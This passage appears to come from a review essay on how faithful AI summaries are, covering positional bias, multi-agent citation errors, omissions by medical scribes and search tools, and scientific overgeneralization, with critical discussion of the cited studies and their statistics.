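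In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that the preferred answer faithfully summarized a claim that models reject. This had a bigger effect, cutting the gap from 21.6 points to 10.7. The content of preference data can therefore change how faithfully a model summarizes claims it rejects, at least in a small open model.

It is still unclear why ordinary preference data makes models less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the data marks faithful summaries of false claims as the worse answer. But when they tested the reward model for Tulu 3, a program that scores answers for use in training, it scored the faithful summary higher in 79% of pairs on safety-related topics and 97% on subjective ones. That looks more like a weaker preference for faithfulness on sensitive topics than a preference against it.

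Another proposed cause is that training rewards fluent, confident prose, which teaches models to drop hedges and speakers' names. This could explain attribution drift, and perhaps some overgeneralization, but none of these experiments tested it. The closest evidence doesn't support it. On safety-related topics, the large Tulu 3 model hedged a claim in 2.3% of its summaries before preference training and in 4.9% after. A proper test would vary how confident the preferred answers sound while keeping their accuracy the same.

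### Where the information sits in a long document

Models can also be less faithful to some parts of a long input than to others. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 and earlier summarize groups of documents, or papers divided into sections. An automatic checker matched each summary sentence to the document or section that best supported it. In four of the six datasets, sentences matched to the middle of the input generally had weaker support than those matched to the beginning or end.

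The middle documents might have been harder to summarize. To separate the effect of position from that of content, Wan and colleagues moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end and had GPT-4o summarize the set again. The table gives the average faithfulness score for each arrangement.

| Collection | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.5% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
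| PubMed (medical papers) | 92.6% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| MultiNews (news articles) | 90.0% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| MultiXScience (research abstracts) | 67.6% | 62.1% | 68.2% |
| SummHay (sets of 100 documents) | 62.7% | 66.5% | 84.6% |

Document order clearly matters in some cases, since nothing else changed. But the middle was the worst place for important documents in only two collections, and it was the best in two others. The largest effect was on the longest inputs, which averaged about 88,000 words, where moving the important documents from the beginning to the end raised faithfulness by 22 points. When a user loads many documents into a tool, the summary's faithfulness could therefore depend on their order, and the user has no way of knowing which order is best.

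Newer models differ in how well they use information in long inputs, although the recent tests use question answering and other tasks instead of summaries. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly from any depth in a long input. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions that required inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the input.

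*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that several recent open models often failed to solve a maths problem placed in the middle of 8,000 tokens of other text. Kimi K2.5 solved 40% of the problems there, and a Qwen model solved only 4%. The models could solve the same problems when a second copy appeared at the end, so the problems were not too hard for them.

The effect of position also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test, found that accuracy on questions about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle of the text. But most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence, apparently because they could rely on overlapping words.

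Position may matter less for tools that retrieve a few short passages. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues in which the effect of position was marginal in practical RAG settings, because it applied to distracting passages as well as relevant ones.

### Errors late in long summaries

Where a claim appears in a summary can also matter. For *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had six models summarize Wikipedia articles of up to about 8,000 tokens. Some summaries were almost a third as long as the article. The researchers divided each summary into fifths, broke its sentences into atomic claims and used an automatic checker to score how well the article supported them.

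For five of the six models, the last fifth scored about 5 points lower than the average of the other four fifths. GPT-4o mini's score, for example, fell from 83% in the first fifth to 76% in the last. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, whose last fifth scored slightly better than the rest. When people checked summaries by a small Llama model, they found a much larger drop, averaging 16 points across article lengths. The automatic checker may therefore understate the drop.

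In *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), five models summarized several documents at once, and their summaries also had more hallucinations towards the end. All the models in both studies are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Yang and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that any summary ends with less important material, which is easier to get wrong. They compared the Llama model's summaries with human-written summaries of news articles. The sources' support for the human summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, while support for the model's summaries fell below 60% in the last fifth. So the usual order of information in summaries can't be the whole explanation.

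The other explanation is that a model increasingly attends to its own earlier sentences instead of the source. Llama's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the text as it writes, fit this explanation. Qwen's weights stayed more even, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its sliding window, which limits how far back the model can attend. When they turned the window off, the last fifth of the summary usually got worse relative to the rest, in one case by about 9 points.

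That experiment is less convincing than it first appears, because its 16,000-token window was longer than the longest article and its summary combined, so it shouldn't have excluded anything. Gemma 3's sliding window is much shorter, and its summaries still got worse at the end. The decline is well documented in these older models, but its cause is unknown.

One partial remedy is to summarize a document in pieces and merge the results. This raised the last fifth's score from 64% to 75% for the Llama model. But Wan and colleagues found that merging separate summaries made GPT-4o's final summaries less faithful overall. Merging also gives the model another chance to introduce errors, a problem that grows in systems where several agents rewrite one another's work.

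### Errors in multi-agent systems

In many deep research systems, a searcher agent finds web pages and extracts or summarizes their contents, a researcher turns those results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three such systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which were the highest-ranked open-source systems on a leading benchmark in May 2026.

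Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the input that particular agent received. That way, an agent that accurately repeats an earlier agent's mistake doesn't get the blame for it. An LLM judge examines one sentence at a time:

1. It looks for every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
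2. It sets aside passages that arrived without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. It checks whether the sentence has any citations of its own. If not, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If those passages don't support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations.

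AI-Q's orchestrator reported that Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings, but left the claim uncited because it dropped the researcher agent's link to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. Another output had a citation, but an insufficient one. A researcher agent wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and the press release it cited supported the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from other documents.

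"Hallucination" has a narrow meaning here. One sentence about Japanese consumers counted as a hallucination because it included points missing from the orchestrator's input, even though the web page it cited discussed some of those points. The missing points may have come from the model's training data.

The researchers ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table gives the share of sampled sentences with any of the four errors.

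| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing one web page | (none) | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarizing several web pages together | 62.0% | (none) | (none) |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting chapters | (none) | 61.6% | (none) |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest errors. Passages copied from single pages were also reliable, with errors in 3.8% of AI-Q's and 6.4% of MS-Agent's. Combining documents may cause errors, but these results can't establish this because the systems differ in other ways. For example, an outside search service wrote AI-Q's multi-page summaries, while the other two systems used their own models. A fair test would have the same model summarize the same pages separately and together.

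The model's strength also seems to matter. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator runs on a stronger model than the researcher, and hallucinations made up a much smaller share of its errors. TrajectoryKit uses one small model for every role, and hallucinations made up most of the errors at every stage. But Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an observation, because they didn't compare different models in the same role within the same system.

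Many mistakes in an agent's notes never reach the final report. To trace the errors that do appear there, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence in the report that its citations don't support and check whether the orchestrator handled its input correctly. If it did, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and check that agent the same way.

In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final report, even though it made fewer errors per sentence than the researcher. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. The orchestrator introduced 52.6% of final errors in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit, which often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

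These shares may overstate how many errors the orchestrator introduced. The search works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if both the researcher and the orchestrator introduced errors into a sentence, only the orchestrator's counts. The judge is also imperfect. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its label exactly matched the human annotators' final label 76% of the time. The annotators sometimes disagreed too, and a third person settled those cases.

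Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original passages from the pages the notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to just under 70% without reducing the overall quality of the reports. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the original passages and to 91.0% with the new instruction.

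The 5-point gain in recall could be luck, because the test had only 50 questions and each recall score has a standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) of 3 to 4 points. After the new instruction, citation problems also fell from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's errors, which fits the intended effect somewhat better than the recall gain does.

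## What do summaries leave out?

Suppose a woman gives a grounded summarizer the tessavan item and asks whether the drug would help her father, who is 72 and has migraine. It replies:

> In a 12-week trial of 84 adults with migraine, those taking tessavan averaged seven attacks a month, compared with eight for those taking a placebo. A neurologist who was not involved in the study called it "a promising first step".

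The item supports every claim in this answer, but the answer leaves out that the trial excluded people over 65. The daughter will probably conclude that there is some evidence the drug would help her father, because she asked about a 72-year-old and assumes the answer would tell her if the trial had included nobody that age. The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of inference in conversation. Listeners expect speakers to provide the relevant facts, so they also draw conclusions from what speakers leave out. The quotation has the same problem because it ends just before Feld's reservation about prescribing the drug.

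### Accurate medical answers that mislead

*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that AI search tools routinely give patients fluent answers, with reputable citations, that leave them with a different understanding from the one the sources would have given. Patients usually ask for a practical reason, such as deciding whether to have an operation. The tools answer the literal question using sentences from documents that had a broader purpose, such as weighing the operation's benefits against its risks.

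An AI answer to the search "should i get double mastectomy for cancer" said, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. It left out the cited page's explanation that removing both breasts has no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. Without that context, the patients' motives look like a reason to have the operation.

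Wong and colleagues also put 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. The queries covered 13 diagnoses, all controversial in the medical literature, and 28 procedures. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned a fact the patient would probably want to know.

| Search | Fact | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a disputed diagnosis | The diagnosis is disputed | 100% | 100% |
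| Symptoms of a disputed diagnosis | The diagnosis is disputed | 56% | 69% |
| Complications of a procedure | Any figure for how common they are | 4% | 5% |
| Complications of a procedure | The procedure's benefits | 6% | 10% |

The results for disputed diagnoses are the most convincing. Both tools always mentioned the dispute when the search was for the name alone, so they could find it, but adding the word "symptoms" removed it from many answers. The results for complications are weaker evidence, because the percentages don't show how often the cited pages also lacked the missing figures or benefits.

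The central claim, though, is about what patients understand, and the researchers studied only the answers. A direct test would give some people the AI answer and others the source pages, then ask both groups what they believe and what they would do. It would also help to compare the AI answers with ordinary search results for the same queries. The pages cited for "why is this procedure safe" and "why is it dangerous" barely overlapped, but a search engine without AI might also return different pages for those two questions. The researchers designed the queries to expose these problems, so the percentages don't apply to medical searches in general. The tools have also changed since the tests in the winter of 2024–25.

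Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a tool should return what users ask for, because a patient searching for complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested information clutters the answer. They reply that people tend to search for health information that confirms what they already think, and that showing them contrary material reduces this bias. This reply is persuasive for disputed diagnoses, since patients can't ask about a dispute they have never heard of, but less so for complications, where a patient can easily ask a second question about benefits.

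### Counting omissions in clinical notes

Researchers have counted omissions most carefully in clinical note-writing tools, often called AI scribes. People who say omission is the most common error usually cite three audits by human reviewers.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), trainee doctors read scripts of 11 real consultations aloud to two commercial AI scribes, then checked the 44 draft notes for errors. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) had ChatGPT write three notes from each of 14 transcripts of simulated consultations. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes on simulated consultations.

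| Audit | Definition of an omission | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Key information that the note leaves out | 83% for one product, 54% for the other |
| Anderson and colleagues | A missing item from a list of key facts for each consultation | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | A missing item from a list of key facts for each consultation | 86.3% |

These audits are less independent than they look. Anderson and colleagues reused Kernberg's 14 consultations and lists of key facts, and each of the other two audits shares two authors with theirs. Checking summaries against a list also makes omissions easier to find than invented facts, which won't be on the list.

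The share of errors that are omissions also doesn't measure how often a tool omits something. If a developer eliminated every invented fact and changed nothing else, omissions would make up a larger share of the errors without becoming more frequent. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, though, the product with the larger share of omissions also had more omissions per note (2.5 versus 1.5).

### One note in three

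A much larger audit found a far lower share. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations were recordings from public research collections, some with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote the other 40. An AI model searched each note twelve times for possible errors. Two LLM judges from different companies then tried to refute the 5,898 possible errors that seemed important enough to check, and a third judge settled disagreements.

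At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. The figure falls to 24.8% without invented names and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might not have needed to guess. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the surviving findings.

The judges rejected most of the candidate omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 of those rejections:

- In 42.5%, the missing fact didn't matter enough.
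- In 25%, the fact appeared somewhere else in the note.
- In 22.5%, a note of that kind didn't need it.
- In 7.5%, the judges seemed to have rejected a real omission.
- In one case, the consultation had never contained the fact.

The overall error rate depended heavily on how strictly the judges reviewed candidate errors. Fox and colleagues first told the judges to reject a candidate if the note was at all defensible, then reran a fifth of the notes with an instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of these notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians who checked samples of the original results upheld 32 of 33 findings, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be errors. A practising doctor would therefore probably find errors in more than the original 31.3% of notes.

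Fox and colleagues suggest that differences in how auditors count errors could also explain why published omission shares vary so much. Strictness alone doesn't seem to explain the variation, since omissions ranged from 22% to 34% of findings across the four review standards they compared, still well below 54%. The search for candidate errors may matter more, though Fox and colleagues didn't measure its effect. Only one of the twelve searches looked specifically for omissions, whereas two of the human audits began with a list of facts that each note should contain.

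The gap nearly disappears when we compare the share of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors to rate 356 AI drafts from their own appointments, and the doctors reported omissions in 18%. The researchers defined an omission as information the doctor would have included if writing the note without AI. Half of the ratings came more than about four hours after the appointment, so the doctors may have forgotten some of the details that the AI left out.

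### How serious are the omissions?

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 50 doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from recorded consultations. The notes were generated with 18 combinations of prompts and procedures. The doctors marked 3.45% of transcript sentences as omitted, meaning they were clinically relevant but missing from the note, and 1.47% of note sentences as hallucinated.

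Those percentages understate how much more common omissions were than hallucinations, because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. The doctors marked 1,712 omissions and 191 hallucinations, so omissions were 90% of the total.

The doctors judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors. Taylor and colleagues also found that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be serious, but they found serious omissions in 7 notes and serious hallucinations in 9. Their doctors worked from memory, while Asgari's checked the transcripts sentence by sentence.

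Reviewers also seem to find more omissions when someone shows them where to look. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI summaries of patients' charts, or about one omission for every three summaries. In their own test, they gave two clinicians lists of possible omissions from 25 AI summaries of hospital stays. The lists contained an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed. The two sets of summaries came from different systems, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but it is easier to confirm that a particular fact is missing than to notice its absence unprompted.

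### Do people leave out less?

Clinicians' own notes are far from complete. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered. In the collection for which they give a breakdown, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies, within the range that the three human audits found for AI notes. But a good note can be brief, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their standard of completeness was higher than the one clinicians write to.

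Asgari and colleagues cite a study by Moramarco and colleagues in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions. Notes by BART, an older language model, averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions. The human notes had fewer omissions, but omissions made up a larger share of their mistakes (80%, compared with 63% for BART).

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts produced fewer errors than people do, but they compare only the major errors in the AI notes with all the errors in the human ones. With minor omissions included, their two best prompts left out 3.4 and 2.2 things per note, still fewer than the four left out of human notes. However, different reviewers counted the human omissions, and Asgari's team had refined its prompts on the same kind of consultations it used to score them.

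*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* found little difference in completeness between physicians' notes and a model's. The same raters gave the physicians' notes 4.16 out of 5 and the model's 4.00, the smallest gap among the six qualities rated. The gap in readability was four times as large.

### Outside medicine

Omission is also common in summaries of other conversations. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) established this for earlier models. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, from everyday chats to meetings and screenplays. They measured completeness, the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary included, and faithfulness, the share of the summary's facts that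 the conversation supported. The table gives completeness first and faithfulness second.

| Model | Everyday chats | Healthcare | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% / 93.1% | 91.2% / 96.5% | 80.7% / 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% / 93.4% | 80.2% / 96.5% | 61.6% / 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.4% / 93.8% | 81.6% / 95.6% | 53.9% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% / 93.9% | 73.7% / 96.5% | 36.5% / 97.6% |

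Of these three kinds of conversation, all four models summarized meetings most faithfully and least completely. GPT-4o's meeting summaries were almost entirely accurate but left out nearly two thirds of the key facts. Someone choosing a tool by its faithfulness score would learn almost nothing about these omissions, because the four models' faithfulness scores on meetings are within about a point of each other, while their completeness scores span 44 points.

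Models that reason before answering generally left out less than similar models that don't, but they were no more faithful and sometimes slightly less so. For example, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B included 68.9% of key facts overall, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary version, but its faithfulness was slightly lower, at 93.9% compared with 95.3%.

Leaving out some of these facts may have been a reasonable way to keep the summaries brief. The models were told only to summarize the conversation, with no length or intended reader specified, and an average meeting had about 20 key facts. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose most of those facts, and people decided only the cases where its judgment was uncertain. Models newer than those tested may also leave out less.

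In the EBU and BBC's audit of news assistants, missing context was less common than sourcing or accuracy problems. But the journalists who did the audit judged short answers to specific questions, and those answers need fewer facts than a summary of a whole meeting.

### What disappears most often

Errors about medicines and allergies are the most consistent problem in clinical notes. They were the largest group of errors in the audit of 565 notes, although that group includes wrong details as well as missing ones. Anderson and colleagues also found that medication errors were the most common, and two of their five scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

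AI scribes can leave out a diagnosis even when the doctor says it aloud. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. All the errors of this kind came from one of the three products, in both of its note templates, so the cause may be that product's format. But Anderson and colleagues also saw scribes omit diagnoses and reasoning that doctors had explained aloud.

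Summaries of medical consultations report examination findings and test results more accurately than the patient's history. For a typical consultation, the notes that Kernberg and colleagues tested correctly reported 87% of the examination findings, vital signs and test results, compared with 67% of the assessment and plan and 64% of the history of the current illness. Asgari and colleagues found a similar weakness in the history, with 55% of major omissions concerning the patient's current problems and 35% concerning past medical, family or social history.

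AI search answers about medical procedures tend to leave out facts that put a risk in proportion, such as how rare a complication is. In summaries of research, a missing qualifier can also make a finding sound broader than it was.

Omissions seem to be less common when the required facts are known in advance. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a tool that used video and sound to record details such as a medicine's name, strength and dosing directions. Among 2,160 details, it left out 10 and got 36 wrong, whereas omissions usually outnumber errors. Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes by revising a prompt. They added an instruction always to record whether the patient had drug allergies, but they also changed several other instructions, so we don't know how much that one helped. For the tessavan item, the equivalent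 would be an instruction to report whom a trial excluded.

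## Do summaries claim more than their sources do?

A summary of the tessavan trial that leaves out the age limit makes the result look broader than it was. A generic statement such as "tessavan reduces migraine attacks" can have the same effect through its wording alone.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often AI summaries of research claim more than their sources do. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 600 of full medical articles. They then checked the results stated in each text for three markers of a broad claim.

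| Marker | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Tessavan reduces migraine attacks. | The participants have disappeared, and the claim covers the drug in general. |
| Present tense | Some adults with migraine have fewer attacks on tessavan. | "Some" keeps this from being a generic, but a past result has become a fact about patients now. |
| Recommendation | Adults with migraine should try tessavan. | A description has become advice, although Feld wanted a larger trial before prescribing the drug. |

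A text counted as having a broad conclusion if it contained any of these markers. In one case, an abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

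### How often models broadened a finding

The medical abstracts show most clearly what the models added, because only 20 of the 100 already had a broad conclusion. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had one, so the models had few chances to add one. The table shows what share of the summaries of medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

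| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | (not tested) |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | (not tested) |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | (not tested) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | (not tested) |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

LLaMA 3.3 had the highest rate of broad conclusions, and the Claude models generally had the lowest. Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the abstracts, but Claude's rate rose with each version they tested, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did.

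For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion, but the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the three models' summaries, taken together, as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

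LLaMA 3.3's summaries of the medical abstracts were broad about 4.5 times as often as the abstracts were, but the odds ratio is about 32. Odds are the number of cases with some feature divided by the number without it, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. LLaMA 3.3 wrote 89 broad summaries and 11 narrow ones, so its odds were 89/11, or about 8.1. The odds for the abstracts were 20/80, or 0.25, and 8.1 divided by 0.25 is about 32.

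An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. The study's abstract still describes its odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* (2025) repeated the claim. If 20% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the share. The 4.85 figure also combines models with very different results. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers used it through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

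### Is a broader summary a worse one?

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. They accept that generics can be legitimate, since science aims at general conclusions and readers want to know what a result means for them. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, described the models' conclusions as "inaccurate" in up to 73% of cases, but the study shows only that those conclusions were broader than the ones in the source.

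In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to both of the study's comparisons because abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually cautious and the *Journal Watch* summaries are a specialized form that experts write for clinicians. Most readers want a summary to explain what the results mean, which requires some generalizing, and scientists generalize far more freely in the discussion sections of their own papers. On this view, the study may have detected a difference between two kinds of writing rather than a fault in the models.

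Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims in that text, and that the researchers who wrote it may have avoided broader claims because they lacked the evidence. They also concede that *Journal Watch* may not represent human summaries in general, because press officers and marketing departments have stronger incentives to hype research. Peters told Live Science that generalization can seem harmless or even helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

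Their argument is stronger for some broadened sentences than for others. A 72-year-old could easily take "tessavan reduces migraine attacks" as a reason to try the drug. "In a 12-week trial of 84 adults, those taking tessavan average seven attacks a month" would also count as broad because it is in the present tense, but it would mislead almost nobody.

The results depend heavily on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results in detail for the four older models, across eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of newly broad summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so a switch to a generic usually changes the tense too. The percentages are therefore good evidence that models change the wording of findings, but they don't show how often the change would mislead a reader.

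### How people and models interpret generics

Generics are ambiguous even in everyday speech. People accept "lions have manes" although many lions have none, and they reject "lions are male" although more lions are male than have manes. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether different readers interpret scientific generics the same way. They recruited 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, and collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

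Each participant rated 18 one-sentence findings, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Some findings were generics, some were in the past tense, and some had a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". In one question, they rated how widely the finding applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did on that scale, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher, so both models were further from the scientists than the public was.

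Across all participants, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points and hedging by 0.30. But laypeople still interpreted past-tense findings much more broadly than the scientists did. This counts against Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that developers make their models report results in the past tense. The change would improve a model's score on their test, but it might not help lay readers much.

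Peters and colleagues also asked people and AI models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized treatment effect. Among the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the generic wording, which many called overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording 52% of the time, on the grounds that hedges could "dilute the message" for ordinary readers, while DeepSeek chose it only 4% of the time.

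Participants rated isolated sentences, so the ratings don't establish what people would conclude from a whole summary. The researchers also didn't measure how familiar participants were with each finding. Someone who already knows the evidence on statins has good reason to think a finding about statins applies widely, however it is worded.

### Overstatement that is already in the source

A summary can closely match its source's wording and still overstate the research if the source is an abstract that is more confident than the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate, on a scale of 1 to 10, how strongly each of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion.

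In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the weakest claims on average. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were similarly strong in all three sections. Many AI tools can access only the abstract when the full paper is behind a paywall, so their summaries may miss the more cautious claims in the discussion.

Thelwall's finding also complicates Grawitch's argument that abstracts are an unusually cautious standard. But Thelwall measured how strongly authors stated their main result, while Grawitch was concerned with speculation beyond it. A discussion section can state the main result more cautiously than the abstract and still speculate more. Thelwall's eight journals also all came from one publisher, MDPI, and may not resemble the elite medical journals in the summary test. Thelwall used only one model and didn't compare its ratings with people's, reasoning that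 the question was how an LLM would interpret the text.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models pass on a source's overstatement. The study used 30 cancer trial abstracts whose authors had played up the treatment's benefits even though it had made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, a practice known as spin. Other researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin for an earlier study. Both versions described the same trial, so any difference in how a reader judged the treatment had to come from the wording.

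All 22 models rated the treatment as more beneficial after reading the version with spin than after reading the version without it. For every model, the difference was larger than the 0.71 points (on a scale of 0 to 10) that the earlier study found among human experts. The models then wrote plain-language summaries of both versions, and three models rated the treatment again from the summaries alone. Their ratings were still 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary was of the version with spin.

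Claude 3.5 Sonnet could identify spin with 97% accuracy when asked to look for it, so a model could recognize spin and still be influenced by it. The models are now old, however, and LLMs rated the summaries. Since LLMs were more sensitive to spin than people, the summaries might sway human readers less than the ratings suggest.

The sources themselves may be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging fell by 22.8% in abstracts at four machine-learning and language-processing venues after LLMs came into wide use, while assertive language stayed about the same. Researchers may be losing some hedges when they use LLMs to polish their abstracts, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in the field.

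### Tests of newer models

The newest models in Peters and Chin-Yee's test date from early 2025. Grawitch later ran an informal check on one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper, using their three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broadening did not reliably appear. Larger tests of recent models measure different things, so nobody knows how often current models would broaden a finding by Peters and Chin-Yee's standard.

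*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tests seven systems that write long cited reports. The paper's program extracts a report's main conclusions and searches all the documents the report cites, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. An LLM judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no stronger than the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading, and 4 or more as severe. The table gives results for the largest of the paper's four sets of questions.

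| System | Materially overstated conclusions | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

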